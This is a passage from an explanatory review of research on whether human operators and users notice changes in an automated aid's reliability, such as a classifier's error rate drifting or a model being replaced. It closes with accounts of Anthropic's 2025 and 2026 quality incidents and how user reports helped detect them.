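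Suppose an operator is sure that the error rate is 5% and then sees two errors in a row. If changes come once in 1,000 decisions, the probability that one has just happened is about 0.6%. An operator who assumed that changes come once in 30 decisions would put the probability at 17%. Massey and Wu's participants assumed roughly that rate when changes actually came once in 50. Even if nothing has changed, two errors in a row turn up about every 420 decisions, so an operator who assumed the higher rate would often see reason to worry.

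This prediction can hold even if operators also miss small rises in the error rate, because the same habit can produce both mistakes. Massey and Wu built their theory on work by Griffin and Tversky, who found in 1992 that people pay too much attention to how striking the evidence looks and too little to how much of it there is. Three errors in the last ten decisions look more alarming than 30 in the last 300. But three in ten is only about five times as likely at a 10% error rate as at 5%, while 30 in 300 is about 490 times as likely. An operator who judges by the proportion alone will react to short bad runs, which are mostly chance, and overlook the long record that shows a real change.

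An operator who reviews checked decisions in batches of ten, and reports a change whenever at least two in a batch are wrong, will raise about nine false alarms in 1,000 decisions if the error rate stays at 5%. If the rate rises to 10%, the same operator will see nothing unusual in about three batches out of four. Meyniel and colleagues' participants also missed real changes and reported false ones.

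### Forecasting and practice

Massey and Wu's bins changed all at once. In 2011, Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen, in *Demand forecasting behavior*, looked for system neglect where the underlying level could change at every step. Their participants made forecasts from a series of past values. Temporary shocks affected one value only, while permanent shocks moved the level for good. The best forecast in this situation follows the delta rule, with a learning rate of

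α = 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4/W)).

W is the square of the ratio between the size of the permanent shocks and the size of the temporary ones. Without permanent shocks, W is zero and so is the best learning rate, because a surprising value then says nothing about the next one. Katok, Hyndman and colleagues (2023), in *Replication Report for “Demand Forecasting Behavior”*, repeated two of the six original conditions with 274 students at two universities and found the same pattern:

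| Condition | Best learning rate | Original study | Texas | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permanent shocks | 0 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Large permanent shocks | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

According to Kremer and colleagues, these misjudgements harmed forecasts more in stable environments than in unstable ones. A classifier is very stable by this measure. If its error rate wandered at random and typically moved by five percentage points over 1,000 checked decisions, the best learning rate would be about 0.007, far below the 0.17 that Norton and colleagues found.

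Practice helps people detect changes, but it helps least in conditions like those the classifier's operator faces. In Massey and Wu's studies, the system changed with every sequence, so participants had little chance to get used to one. In *Learning to Detect Change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2013) therefore gave each of 240 people 20 sequences from a single system, and told them after each sequence when the switch had happened. Over the session, average earnings rose from 84% to 87% of what an ideal observer would have earned. People improved mainly when signals were precise. In the last four sequences, 39 of 48 comparisons between systems still fitted the theory.

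Li and colleagues think that inconsistent feedback explains much of the difference. When signals are noisy, a red ball often follows a blue one, so participants who correctly suspect a switch often see immediate evidence against it. The share of blue balls immediately followed by a red one accounted for 40% of the variation in learning across the 12 systems. Twelve systems are too few to prove the explanation, but if it is right, operators would have trouble learning too, because even after a classifier's error rate has risen to 10%, a correct label follows nine out of ten errors. Operators also rarely find out afterwards when a change happened, and they may experience only one or two changes, compared with up to 20 for Li and colleagues' participants.

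Participants overreacted on average in the stable, noisy systems, but the fitted model suggests that they gave noisy signals about the right weight from the start. By the end, their assumptions about how often the most stable systems would switch were also close to correct. There is therefore less reason to expect false alarms from an experienced operator than from a new one.

### People who see too many changes or too few

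Averages hide large differences between people. Steyvers and Brown, in *Prediction and Change Detection*, asked nine observers, including themselves, to predict which button on a grid would light up next. The lit buttons clustered around one place, which had a 10% chance of jumping on each of 1,500 trials. Some observers were too "twitchy" and moved their predictions after every chance fluctuation, while others moved too little and missed small jumps. Both groups made larger errors than the observers in between. A twitchy chatbot user might similarly insist that a company has secretly replaced its chatbot when it hasn't.

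Neither kind of observer was necessarily reasoning badly. Steyvers and Brown reproduced their predictions fairly well with an ideal observer that had the wrong belief about how often jumps happen. On this view, a twitchy observer reasons sensibly but overestimates how often jumps happen. Such a wrong belief can't fully explain system neglect, because Massey and Wu told their participants the correct figures. An operator, unlike those participants, usually has to guess how often a classifier changes.

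Other researchers describe the two mistakes as a confusion between noise, which is the scatter of single outcomes, and volatility. Both make outcomes more variable, but noise calls for a lower learning rate and volatility for a higher one. Piray and Daw (2021) point out in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* that a person has to estimate the two together, so a mistake about one distorts the other. Someone who underestimates the noise in a classifier's record will mistake a chance cluster of errors for a change, while underestimating its volatility will lead them to attribute a real rise in errors to chance.

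Piray and Daw (2024), in *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity and volatility in humans*, tested how well people separate volatility from noise. They had 223 people catch bags that an invisible bird dropped. The bird wandered (volatility) and the wind scattered the bags (noise), and each could be weak or strong. On average, people raised their learning rate when the bird wandered more and lowered it when the wind was stronger. But their learning rates were too high overall, especially when the bird hardly moved, which again fits the prediction for stable systems. In the fitted model, 65 people responded to noise as if it were volatility, and 64 responded to volatility as if it were noise.

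Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, got a less favourable result. Their 70 participants chose between two shapes whose wins and losses varied in both volatility and noise. Participants learned faster when volatility was high but did not consistently learn more slowly when noise was high. When volatility was low, extra noise even made them learn faster. Pulcu and Browning reproduced this behaviour by limiting an ideal observer to distinguishing only a few levels of noise and volatility. They conclude that people respond rationally to imprecise estimates. The same imprecision might help explain system neglect, since a person who can only tell "often" from "rarely" will treat a 2% chance and a 5% chance much alike.

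*Environmental dynamics shape human learning*, the study with the paddle and the beams of light, offers a possible reason why the two experiments disagree. Noise makes an error of a given size less informative, but it also makes large errors more common, and people learn more from large errors. Which effect is stronger depends on the task.

Fang and Piray (2026) ran the largest experiment so far, reported in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*. They gave the bird task to 2,532 people. Under strict criteria, 526 responded correctly to both noise and volatility, 349 treated noise as change, and 315 treated change as noise. More than half fitted none of these groups. Compared with people who treated change as noise, those who treated noise as change scored higher on questionnaires about anxiety and depression, and lower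 on ones about gambling and similar problems. But these differences were only about 0.2 standard deviations, and *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity* found mixed evidence for the link with anxiety, so a questionnaire would be a poor way to find out which operators are likely to raise false alarms.

### Errors that come in clusters

People can tell noise from volatility because the two affect the order of outcomes differently. If the bird has moved to the right, several bags in a row will land to the right of where a person expected them, but if the wind blew one bag to the right, the next is as likely to land on the left. Volatility therefore raises autocorrelation, the correlation between successive data points, while noise lowers it. Piray and Daw found that people use this clue. Participants' learning rates rose after two misses in the same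 direction and fell after two in opposite directions.

Fang and Piray found that people could also separate noise from volatility, on average, when outcomes had only two possible values. In their second experiment, 723 people guessed which side of a beach a hidden animal had visited. But the animal sometimes switched sides completely, which is a far bigger change than a few percentage points in an error rate. If a classifier spends half of a long period at a 5% error rate and the other half at 10%, the correlation between one outcome and the next is only about 0.009, far too small for anyone to notice by watching the labels.

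Autocorrelation can also mislead people, because it can occur without a lasting change. In *Change detection under autocorrelation*, Speekenbrink, Twyman and Harvey (2012) asked 50 people to act as trainee flood engineers and look at graphs of the water level at 60 places over 50 hours. Half of the graphs contained a lasting rise. In some graphs the random fluctuations were independent, while in others a high level tended to persist for a while before fading.

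| Correlation between successive fluctuations | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 76% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 77% | 24% |

When fluctuations were correlated rather than independent, participants detected real changes about as often but reported false ones four times as often. Most participants seemed to look for the step that best fitted the graph and then judge whether it was large compared with the scatter around it. This rule works when fluctuations are independent, but it leads people to underestimate how far correlated ones can stray by chance. Even an ideal observer that Speekenbrink and colleagues built to allow for the correlation reported a change in 16% of the series that had none.

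A classifier's errors often come in clusters too. If the vessel classifier mislabels 4% of ships in clear weather and 14% on the one day in ten that is foggy, an operator who checks 50 labels a day will see seven or more errors about once in 17 days. If the errors were independent, with the same overall rate of 5%, that would happen about once in 85 days. An operator who assumed independence would therefore mistake many foggy days for a change in the classifier. Errors can also cluster when one ship appears in several images in a row, because the classifier may repeat its mistake. To avoid these false alarms, an operator would have to compare foggy days only with other foggy days, and count five wrong labels for one ship as a single error.

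## How closely do operators follow an aid whose reliability changes?

Most of the experiments described so far used rings, balls or bags in place of a real system. In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) used a task much closer to the vessel classifier. Students at the University of Western Australia identified ships with the help of an automated aid whose reliability changed without notice.

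Strickland and colleagues, who later reanalysed the data, describe the task. Each vessel appeared as a small circle on a map of the sea, and participants used a set of rules to classify it as one of six types, such as cargo vessel. They said how confident they were, saw the aid's answer and chose whether to accept it. After every decision, the computer showed them the correct answer and asked how likely the aid was to be right next time.

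In one experiment, the aid's reliability switched between 95% and 55% every 40 decisions for two groups, one starting at 95% and the other at 55%. A third group's aid stayed at 75%. In another experiment, the aid's reliability started at 90%, fell to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 decisions, and returned to 90% for the remaining 80.

Participants' estimates followed the changes slowly and never fully caught up. In the group whose aid started at 95% reliability, the slower of the two learning rates that Strickland and colleagues fitted averaged 0.03. If the aid falls from 95% to 55%, a running average with that rate is still at about 67% when the aid switches back 40 decisions later. In the group whose aid started at 55%, the slower rate was only 0.01, so a running average would close a third of the gap in 40 decisions.

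Participants also gave clearly lower estimates just after the aid had made a mistake than just after it had been right. This reaction was misguided here, because the researchers had fixed the number of errors in each block of ten decisions. Each error left fewer for the rest of the block, so the aid was slightly less likely to err again straight away. The same reaction would make more sense in real systems, where errors often come in clusters. But if a supervisor asked for an operator's estimate just after a bad label, the answer would still reflect that label more than the classifier's record.

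Participants who had seen the aid perform badly gave lower estimates of its reliability when it was performing well again. Any slow running average of the aid's performance would produce some of this effect. Even so, operators may keep doubting a classifier for some time after its supplier has repaired it.

People tended to accept the aid's advice when they thought it was more reliable than their own classifications. But Hutchinson and colleagues found that after a period of low reliability, people's estimates of the aid's reliability were a poorer predictor of whether they would accept its advice.

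If operators compare a classifier with themselves in this way, many changes in its reliability won't affect how much they rely on it. Suppose an operator would label 80% of vessels correctly without help, and the classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 90%. The classifier is still more accurate than the operator, so if all mistakes are equally serious, the operator should follow it as readily as before. Unchanged reliance is therefore weak evidence that the operator missed the change.

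### Small drops and steady estimates

Strickland and colleagues reanalysed these two experiments together with an earlier one by the same team, in which an aid's reliability changed from 90% or 60% to 75%. The three experiments had 240 participants in eight groups. They fitted seven models of learning to each person's estimates, plus a baseline in which the estimate stays constant apart from random scatter.

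The two-kernel delta rule, which switches from a slow running average to a fast one when the two differ enough, did best in seven of the eight groups. It came second in the eighth, but only because one participant answered unusually. An ordinary delta rule couldn't reproduce both the strong reaction to the latest outcome and the slow movement over dozens of decisions.

The results for individuals were much less uniform. One model was clearly the best for 83% of participants, but it was often not the two-kernel rule, which accounted for at most 48% of these clear cases in any group. The baseline accounted for between 4% and 47%. Its share was highest in the group whose aid dropped only from 90% to 70%:

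| Reliability during the drop | Ideal observer's delay | Errors in the whole session | Clear cases whose estimates never updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | about 25 decisions | 24 | 47% |
| 50% | about 10 decisions | 32 | 26% |
| 30% | about 6 decisions | 40 | 4% |

The delays are for an ideal observer who knows both error rates and accepts one false alarm per 1,000 decisions. Such an observer would therefore usually have had time to detect even the smallest drop, yet 47% of the clear cases gave estimates that looked no different from a constant. The groups were small, though. Judging from the percentages, 47% was nine people out of 19.

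Laziness is an unlikely explanation, because the slider returned to 50% before every answer and participants had to move it each time to repeat an estimate. The researchers had also excluded people who mostly left it at 50%. A better objection is that the method for comparing models penalises complicated ones. Someone who lowered their estimate slightly during the drop could still count as never updating, because the improvement in fit would be too small to justify adding a learning rate to the model. The researchers had also told everyone in this experiment that the aid had been 90% reliable in the past, and it was 90% reliable for three-quarters of the session.

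The number of errors may matter as much as the size of the drop. In the groups with switching reliability and in the group with a constant 75%, participants also saw 40 errors in 160 decisions, and the baseline accounted for only 7% to 17% of clear cases. So most people's estimates changed even when the aid's reliability was constant. People seem to revise their estimates when they see errors, whether or not reliability has changed, and the aid with the small drop made fewer errors. The team's earlier experiment doesn't fit this pattern, since the group that saw more errors also had more people who never updated (30% compared with 21%).

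Either explanation suggests that the vessel classifier's operator would struggle to notice its change. The small drop tripled the aid's error rate, from 10% to 30%, and each decision during it gave about seven times as much evidence of the change as a checked decision does after the classifier's error rate goes from 5% to 10%. A good classifier also makes few errors. The operator's one advantage is that the classifier's change lasts, while participants had only 40 decisions in which to notice the drop.

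### When people have to say that something changed

Estimates don't show whether people would have reported a change. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes*, Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024) asked people directly to report changes. Twenty students wore virtual-reality headsets and watched a robot arm sort objects into two bins, at four seconds per object. The robot put 25%, 50% or 75% of the objects in the correct bin. When a student pressed a button to say they understood how reliable the robot was, its reliability either stayed the same or jumped to one of the other two levels. The student then had to report any change and say whether the robot had become better or worse.

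Students were right in 67% of trials when reliability changed by 50 percentage points and in 48% when it changed by 25. When nothing had changed, they said so only 36% of the time, hardly better than guessing between "better", "worse" and "no change". The other 64% of answers were false alarms, which is a very high rate even though most trials did contain a change and reporting one was often a reasonable guess.

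The main problem was that students answered too quickly. They typically answered after watching the robot sort five to seven objects, although the researchers had asked them to wait until they were confident. They took no longer to report small changes than large ones. If they had been responding to evidence, they should have reported large changes sooner. Students who watched for longer were right more often.

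Furuya and colleagues argue that even a simple counting rule would have beaten the students in their study. If a robot improves from 50% to 75% accuracy, an observer who reports an improvement whenever at least four of the next six objects go in the correct bin would detect the change 83% of the time, compared with 50% for the students. But this comparison makes the rule look better than it is, because the observer would also report an improvement about 34% of the time when the robot stayed at 50%. With only six observations, nobody could have done well both on trials where the robot improved and on trials where it stayed the same.

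The classifier's operator would learn almost nothing from seven labels, since even the ideal observer needs about 100 to detect the jump from 5% to 10%. The students also knew when a change might come, whereas an operator who gets no warning has no reason to start watching for one.

### Reliability that changes in steps

The main evidence on gradual change comes from a series of experiments at Dalhousie University. Participants judged whether blue or orange squares were more common in images where the ratio was 51 to 49. An automated aid also gave an answer. Over 300 images, its reliability either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%, changing by ten percentage points after every 50 images. After every ten images, participants rated how much they agreed that they could trust the aid.

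In the first of these experiments, Rittenberg and colleagues gave participants no feedback. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) reports that trust fell in both groups, including the one whose aid was improving. Yet people's accuracy at the task rose or fell with the aid's reliability. Rittenberg and colleagues then tested another group with an aid that started at 70% reliability and reached 100% in the fourth block. This time trust rose until the aid was perfect and then levelled off. They suggest that the 50% aid had been too poor at the start for people to trust it later.

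Holland and colleagues measured reliance, which Rittenberg and colleagues had not, by asking people to answer before they saw the aid's advice and then letting them change their answers. They defined reliance, which they call dependence, as the share of disagreements in which people switched to the aid's answer. People again received no feedback. In a third study, *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) showed people the correct answer after every image, expecting trust to follow the aid's reliability once people could see its mistakes.

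| Design | Trust | Reliance | Accuracy with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, aid starts at 50% or 100% (98 people) | Fell in both groups | Not measured | Followed reliability |
| No feedback, aid starts at 70% (49 people) | Rose, then levelled off | Not measured | Fluctuated without a trend |
| No feedback, people answer before seeing the advice (80 people) | No clear change | Moved slightly in the same direction as reliability | Followed reliability |
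| Feedback after every image (80 people) | No clear change, but higher if the aid started at 100% | Not measured | Followed reliability |

Surprisingly, people whose aid went from perfect to no better than chance showed no clear decline in trust, even though they could see every mistake it made. A lack of feedback therefore can't be the only reason trust stayed flat in the 2024 experiment. People whose aid had improved to 100% accuracy still trusted it less than this group trusted theirs. The size of that difference is uncertain because the published test seems to count repeated ratings by the same person as independent evidence.

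This is hard to reconcile with the vessel experiments, in which people also received feedback after every decision and did revise their estimates. Differences in what people were asked may explain part of the conflict. Hutchinson and colleagues asked for the probability that the aid's next answer would be correct, while Holland and Neyedli asked whether people could trust it. Someone can think that an aid has made more mistakes lately and still call it trustworthy, particularly if they have no better help. The participants also differed, as one team tested students and the other recruited workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk website. Nobody has asked the same people both questions while an aid's reliability changed.

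### Following an aid without trusting it more

Holland and colleagues conclude that reliance can change independently of trust, but their evidence is weaker than it first appears. Reliance rose by about two percentage points per block in the group with the improving aid and fell by about three in the group with the declining aid. The difference between these trends was statistically clear, but neither trend was clearly different from zero. The two groups therefore probably diverged, but the experiment can't show whether the improving aid increased reliance, the declining aid reduced it, or both.

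The changes were also small compared with what was sensible. When a person and an aid disagree, the more accurate one is usually the better choice. Someone whose first answers were right 65% of the time should have ignored the aid when it was 50% reliable and always followed it when it was perfect.

Even these small changes in reliance may not mean that people learned anything about the aid. A perfect aid disagrees with people only when they are wrong, and people tend to feel less sure of their wrong answers. An aid that is right half the time disagrees with them as often when they are right as when they are wrong. People who switched to the aid's answer whenever they felt unsure would therefore switch more often with a better aid, even if their opinion of it never changed.

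The accuracy results have a similar problem, because they can't show that people adjusted their reliance on the aid, let alone that they noticed a change. Suppose someone's first answers are right 65% of the time, and they give way in half of all disagreements, whatever the aid's reliability. As the aid improves from 50% to 100%, their final accuracy rises from under 60% to over 80%, although their behaviour hasn't changed. Holland and Neyedli reasonably infer from the changes in accuracy that people kept relying on the aid.

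A team's results can get worse because its classifier has got worse, even though the operators trust and follow it exactly as before. Their trust can also change when the classifier hasn't. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), people steered a real robot through a slalom course while working on a second task. When the robot's autonomous mode became less reliable, people's trust changed, as did the frequency and timing of their switches between modes. But their trust was more closely related to their own actions than to the robot's performance. An operator who has performed badly might therefore lose trust in a classifier that hasn't changed.

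In Rittenberg and colleagues' experiments, people who were confident in their own ability adjusted their trust more closely to the aid's reliability, perhaps because they felt able to judge the aid. In 2001, Wiegmann, Rich and Zhang found that self-confidence itself can fall when an aid gets worse and rise when it gets better. The later experiments with coloured squares found no such change when people answered first or received feedback. If operators compare a classifier's ability with their own, as the vessel experiments suggest, a decline in the classifier that lowers their opinion of both could leave their reliance unchanged.

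### The timing and direction of a change

People generally trust an aid more the longer it works without a mistake. *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (2023) reports an experiment in simulated air traffic control in which the automation missed one conflict.

Participants' trust in the aid rose steadily until its one miss. They were more likely to catch the miss if the instructions had led them to expect low reliability at that point. Operators may therefore trust a system more and check it less when a change comes late in a deployment. However, one failure after a clean record differs from a rise in an error rate that was never zero.

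A failure also seems to lower trust more than a success raises it, according to evidence that Furuya and colleagues cite. They therefore expected people to detect declines in reliability faster than improvements, but found no clear difference in speed. Students identified declines slightly more often than improvements of the same size (70% compared with 63% for the largest changes), but this difference could have been due to chance.

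*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) proposes that outcome bias and the contrast effect shape how trust changes after each outcome. Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out, and the contrast effect is judging something by comparison with what came before it. If the contrast effect is strong, an error should reduce trust in an aid more after a good run than during a bad one, and most of the loss should come early in a decline. Rittenberg and colleagues found that trust in their declining aid fell only after a delay, but their participants had no feedback and so couldn't recognize the first errors.

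An operator's response to a change also depends on how reliable they thought the aid was to begin with. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, possibly because they expect automation to be flawless and give each error too much weight. If an operator believes that a 95% accurate classifier is right 85% of the time, a fall to 90% gives them no reason to revise that belief, because it brings the true figure closer to their estimate.

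Two older experiments used changes closer in size to the classifier's. In 2017, Yu and colleagues gave people an aid that was 100% reliable for 30 trials, then 90%, 80% and 70% reliable in blocks of 30 trials, in random order. Trust declined steadily during the 70% block but not during the other two. In 2015, Merritt and colleagues varied an aid's reliability between 80% and 95% in steps of five percentage points. People whose trust matched the aid's reliability more closely were hardly any better at the task. Merritt and colleagues didn't publish separate trust scores for the improving and declining aids.

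### Sudden and gradual change in the same aid

None of these experiments compared a sudden change with a gradual one in the same aid. Comparing the vessel experiments with the coloured-square experiments would not replace such a test, because they differed in the task, the participants and the question about the aid.

The coloured-square experiments didn't strictly involve drift either, because reliability jumped by ten percentage points between blocks and stayed constant within them. On average, it changed 40 times as fast as the classifier's error rate does when it rises from 5% to 10% over 1,000 decisions. In Rittenberg and colleagues' version, each jump coincided with a move to a new imaginary site, and the instructions had warned participants that the aid's accuracy could vary between sites. These participants knew when to look for a change, unlike an operator facing silent drift.

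The two-kernel rule at least suggests what a direct comparison might find. With the settings that Strickland and colleagues fitted to one of their groups, two errors within about four labels are usually enough to make the estimate jump. This happens roughly once in 140 labels at a 5% error rate and once in 37 at 10%. Its frequency depends on the classifier's current error rate, not on how quickly it reached that rate. An operator who followed this rule would have these brief jumps more often as the error rate drifted upward. Once the rate settled at 10%, the jumps would be as frequent as after a sudden change.

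## Can users tell that the model behind a system has been replaced?

In most experiments on automated aids, researchers scripted the aid's mistakes, so little changed except its error rate. When a supplier replaces a real model, other things can change too, such as how many results it returns and what kinds of mistake it makes, so users should have more clues. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) tested whether people notice such a replacement. They used two versions of Microsoft's facial recognition software, from 2017 and 2021.

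The 252 participants, recruited online, each did eight searches. In each search, they saw a portrait from the American Civil War and a ranked list of similar faces, and looked for other pictures of the same person. Each search used one of the two models, chosen at random, and participants were not told which. From the second search onwards, they judged whether the model had changed since the previous search.

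The old model returned 378 results per search on average, and the new one returned 20. Average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when correct matches come nearer the top of the list, was 0.41 for the old model and 0.79 for the new one. Yet participants judged only 48.87% of 1,764 comparisons correctly, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

### A habit of saying "different"

| | Said "different" | Said "same" |
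|---|---|---|
| The model had changed | 57% | 43% |
| The model had not changed | 62% | 38% |

Participants were right about 57% of the changes but only 38% of the cases without a change. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that people were better at identifying changes than at recognising that the model had stayed the same, but guessing could produce a similar pattern. Participants answered "different" about 59% of the time, and someone who did so equally often without looking at the results would be right about 59% of the changes and 41% of the other cases.

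A fairer test of skill compares hits with false alarms. Psychologists often use a measure called d′ ("d prime"), which converts each rate into a position on a normal curve and subtracts the false-alarm position from the hit position. A hit rate of 57% lies 0.18 standard deviations above the middle of the curve and a false-alarm rate of 62% lies 0.30 above it, so d′ is about −0.1. Someone who can't detect changes would score zero, and someone with 69% hits and 31% false alarms would score about 1.

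The negative score means that participants said "different" slightly more often when nothing had changed than when the model had changed. If all the comparisons were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. It would probably do so more often here, because each person made seven comparisons. Based on the percentages, the model had changed in about 56% of comparisons, so anyone who always answered "different" would have been right more often than the average participant.

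### What participants went by

Before each answer, participants saw how many results each of the two searches had returned and how long each had taken. The old model returned more than 20 results for 18 of the 20 portraits in the study, and the new model for only three. A participant who assumed that any search with more than 20 results came from the old model would have judged about 78% of comparisons correctly.

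Participants didn't know that the model had been replaced, and they would have had trouble working it out. The old model returned between 4 and 849 results depending on the portrait, so a large change in the number could have been due to a different portrait. Mohanty and colleagues found no sign that the number of results affected people's answers. Speed had no clear effect either, although one model took several seconds longer than the other for some participants.

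Instead, participants relied on how accurate each search had seemed. They rated the model's accuracy after every search, and the more two ratings differed, the more likely they were to say that the model had changed. (The paper's methods section describes this effect in reverse, probably by mistake.) On a scale from −100 to 100, ratings rose by about 24 points for each picture that a participant judged to be another view of the same person.

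How accurate a search seemed depended on the portrait as well as the model, so two searches were far too few for accuracy to be a useful clue. The old model found no correct match for eight of the 20 portraits, and the new one found none for four. Someone who said "different" whenever only one of the two searches contained a correct match would say it in about 45% of cases where the model had changed and about 42% of cases where it hadn't.

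In some ways, the participants' task was harder than noticing a real replacement. A model typically stayed in use for only about two searches before the other replaced it, so participants never had a long record of one model to compare with the next. A regular user whose searches had returned hundreds of faces for months would very probably notice if they began returning about 20. In other ways the task was easier, because participants knew that the model might change and had to consider whether it had after every search. They didn't improve over the seven comparisons. The results are therefore good evidence that people can't recognise a model from one search to the next, but weak evidence that they would miss a lasting replacement.

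People do notice some changes when the system displays them. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) describes an experiment in which an AI advised people whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would fail to repay a loan, and explained its advice. An update partway through changed the explanations for some participants but left everyone's recommendations the same. Participants could tell that the explanations had changed, but the experiment found no reliable evidence that this made them follow the advice more or less often. The operator of a classifier that shows only a label has no explanations to compare.

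### Preferring the better model without recognising it

Participants couldn't say when the model had changed, but they rated the new one higher on average (34, compared with 18 for the old one). Individual ratings varied so much (the standard deviation was about 56 points) that one rating of each model would reveal almost nothing about the difference. Detecting it reliably would take about 210 ratings of each model. Each participant gave only eight ratings, but together they gave 2,016.

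They also worked differently with the new model, spending 17 seconds less on each search, scrolling past 12 fewer results and more often deciding that a face matched. They could do this without knowing that the model had changed, because a short list of good candidates takes less time to examine. Those who believed it had changed behaved much like the others, scrolling through about two more results but not spending more time or comparing more faces.

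The better model seemed to help users only a little. They identified 63% of the correct matches in its results, compared with 56% for the old model. With either model, about 81% of the faces they accepted were correct, and they accepted wrong faces about equally often when the results contained no correct match.

But these figures leave out much of the new model's advantage, because they count only the matches that appeared in the search results. The old model retrieved an average of 54% of the known matches for a portrait, and the new one retrieved 76%. Multiplying these averages by the shares that users identified gives a rough estimate that users would have found about 30% of the known matches with the old model and 48% with the new one. Users could therefore have benefited considerably from a replacement they didn't recognise.

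### Knowing that a model has changed, but not how

Mohanty and colleagues' second study involved ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying people in old photographs. In April 2023, the site added the new model alongside the old one, with a button to switch between them. The users knew which model was new but not how it differed. Over two weeks, each investigated ten photos with both models and kept a diary.

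The ten participants preferred the new model for 54 photos and the old one for 27, and chose both for the other 19. Seven generally favoured the new model. Many found the old model's long lists tiring, but one enjoyed searching through them for a match buried near the end. Another wrote that the models produced similar results, despite noticing that the new one had offered only five candidates.

Their explanations of what had changed conflicted:

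- One user thought the new model was better at matching eyes, ears and mouths, while another thought the old one considered a wider range of features.
- Different users believed that the new model concentrated on facial hair, on hairstyles, or on eyes and the shape of the nose.
- Two thought the old model paid particular attention to hats.
- One suspected that the new model could read words written on the photos.
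- Some found the old model slower, although both took the same time to retrieve results.

Because these users already knew about the change, the study can't show whether they would have noticed it on their own. It does suggest that people can recognise that two models differ, and often prefer the better one, without understanding the difference. Guidelines for designers recommend telling users about updates, but these users saw only the label "new" and made up their own theories about what had changed. Similarly, the operator of an updated vessel classifier could wrongly assume that it now handles fog well, and rely on it in fog.

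### What many users can detect together

In the first study, averaging many accuracy ratings removed much of the noise and revealed a difference that individual participants couldn't detect. Users of a real system can do something similar by pooling their experience.

If the vessel classifier's error rate jumps from 5% to 10%, an ideal observer who checks five decisions a day and accepts one false alarm every 200 days needs about 20 days to detect the jump. If 200 operators each check five decisions a day and combine their records, they have 1,000 decisions a day. With a much stricter threshold, which keeps the false alarm rate at one every 200 days, they can detect the jump after about 345 decisions, or roughly eight hours.

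Most users don't combine records like this, but they do complain after a bad run. Suppose that 1,000 users each check ten labels and complain if at least three are wrong. About 12 of them will complain if the error rate is 5%, and about 70 if it is 10%. At 5%, the number of complaints usually varies by only three or four by chance, so a jump to 70 is unmistakable, even though no individual user has such good evidence.

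Faults at Anthropic in 2025 show both the strength and the weakness of this kind of detection. According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), the company's own account, a bug began sending 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers on August 5. Two more bugs followed on August 25 and 26, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the first bug much more common, and it peaked on August 31 at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

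Complaints spiked on August 29. Anthropic's benchmarks and other evaluations had missed the decline, partly because the models often recovered from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could examine. User reports therefore contained evidence that Anthropic's tests did not. But the three bugs overlapped, so the spike doesn't show which of them people had noticed.

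The reports were less useful for finding the cause. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, and Anthropic didn't immediately connect the complaints with the change in traffic. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too, so some people got a series of bad answers while others, using what looked like the same model, got none. Anthropic introduced its first fixes between September 2 and 4. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), it credited detailed user reports with helping it identify and isolate the bugs.

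Detailed examples also mattered when Claude Code got worse in 2026. Anthropic could not at first reproduce the problems through its staff's use of the tool or its evaluations. One of the three changes responsible was an instruction to write shorter answers, which had passed several weeks of internal testing. A broader set of tests during the investigation showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. The company says that specific, reproducible examples from users enabled it to find and fix the faults.

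A single organisation can sometimes collect enough evidence to detect a change. rentierdigital's blog post *Claude Code Was Broken for 6 Weeks* describes an audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions by an AI director at the chipmaker AMD. The director filed it on April 2, three weeks before Anthropic published its explanation, although Anthropic had been investigating complaints since early March.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 53% of 36 publicly documented AI failures as silent, meaning that they surfaced only through an audit, a user's complaint or a manual review. The true share may be higher, since failures that nobody discovered can't appear in the collection.

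### Complaints about models that haven't changed

In the example with 1,000 users, about 12 people complain even when the error rate is still 5%. All of them are wrong about the classifier, but 12 people agreeing on a forum can look like strong confirmation. The number of complaints is informative only when compared with the usual number. A popular post may also lead readers to blame the model for bad luck they would otherwise have ignored.

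In August 2024, a Reddit user claimed in a widely shared post that Claude had become less capable, and demanded an investigation because "too many people are agreeing with me in the comments", according to The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not*. Anthropic replied that it had found no widespread problem and had changed neither the model nor the system that ran it. The complaint may well have been a false alarm, but Anthropic's evaluations missed real faults a year later, so its failure to find a problem in 2024 isn't conclusive.

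Users can rarely settle such a dispute themselves. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven companies offering both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated model version the chatbot used. Six of the nine companies in the full sample also had terms that restricted benchmarking or could be interpreted that way.

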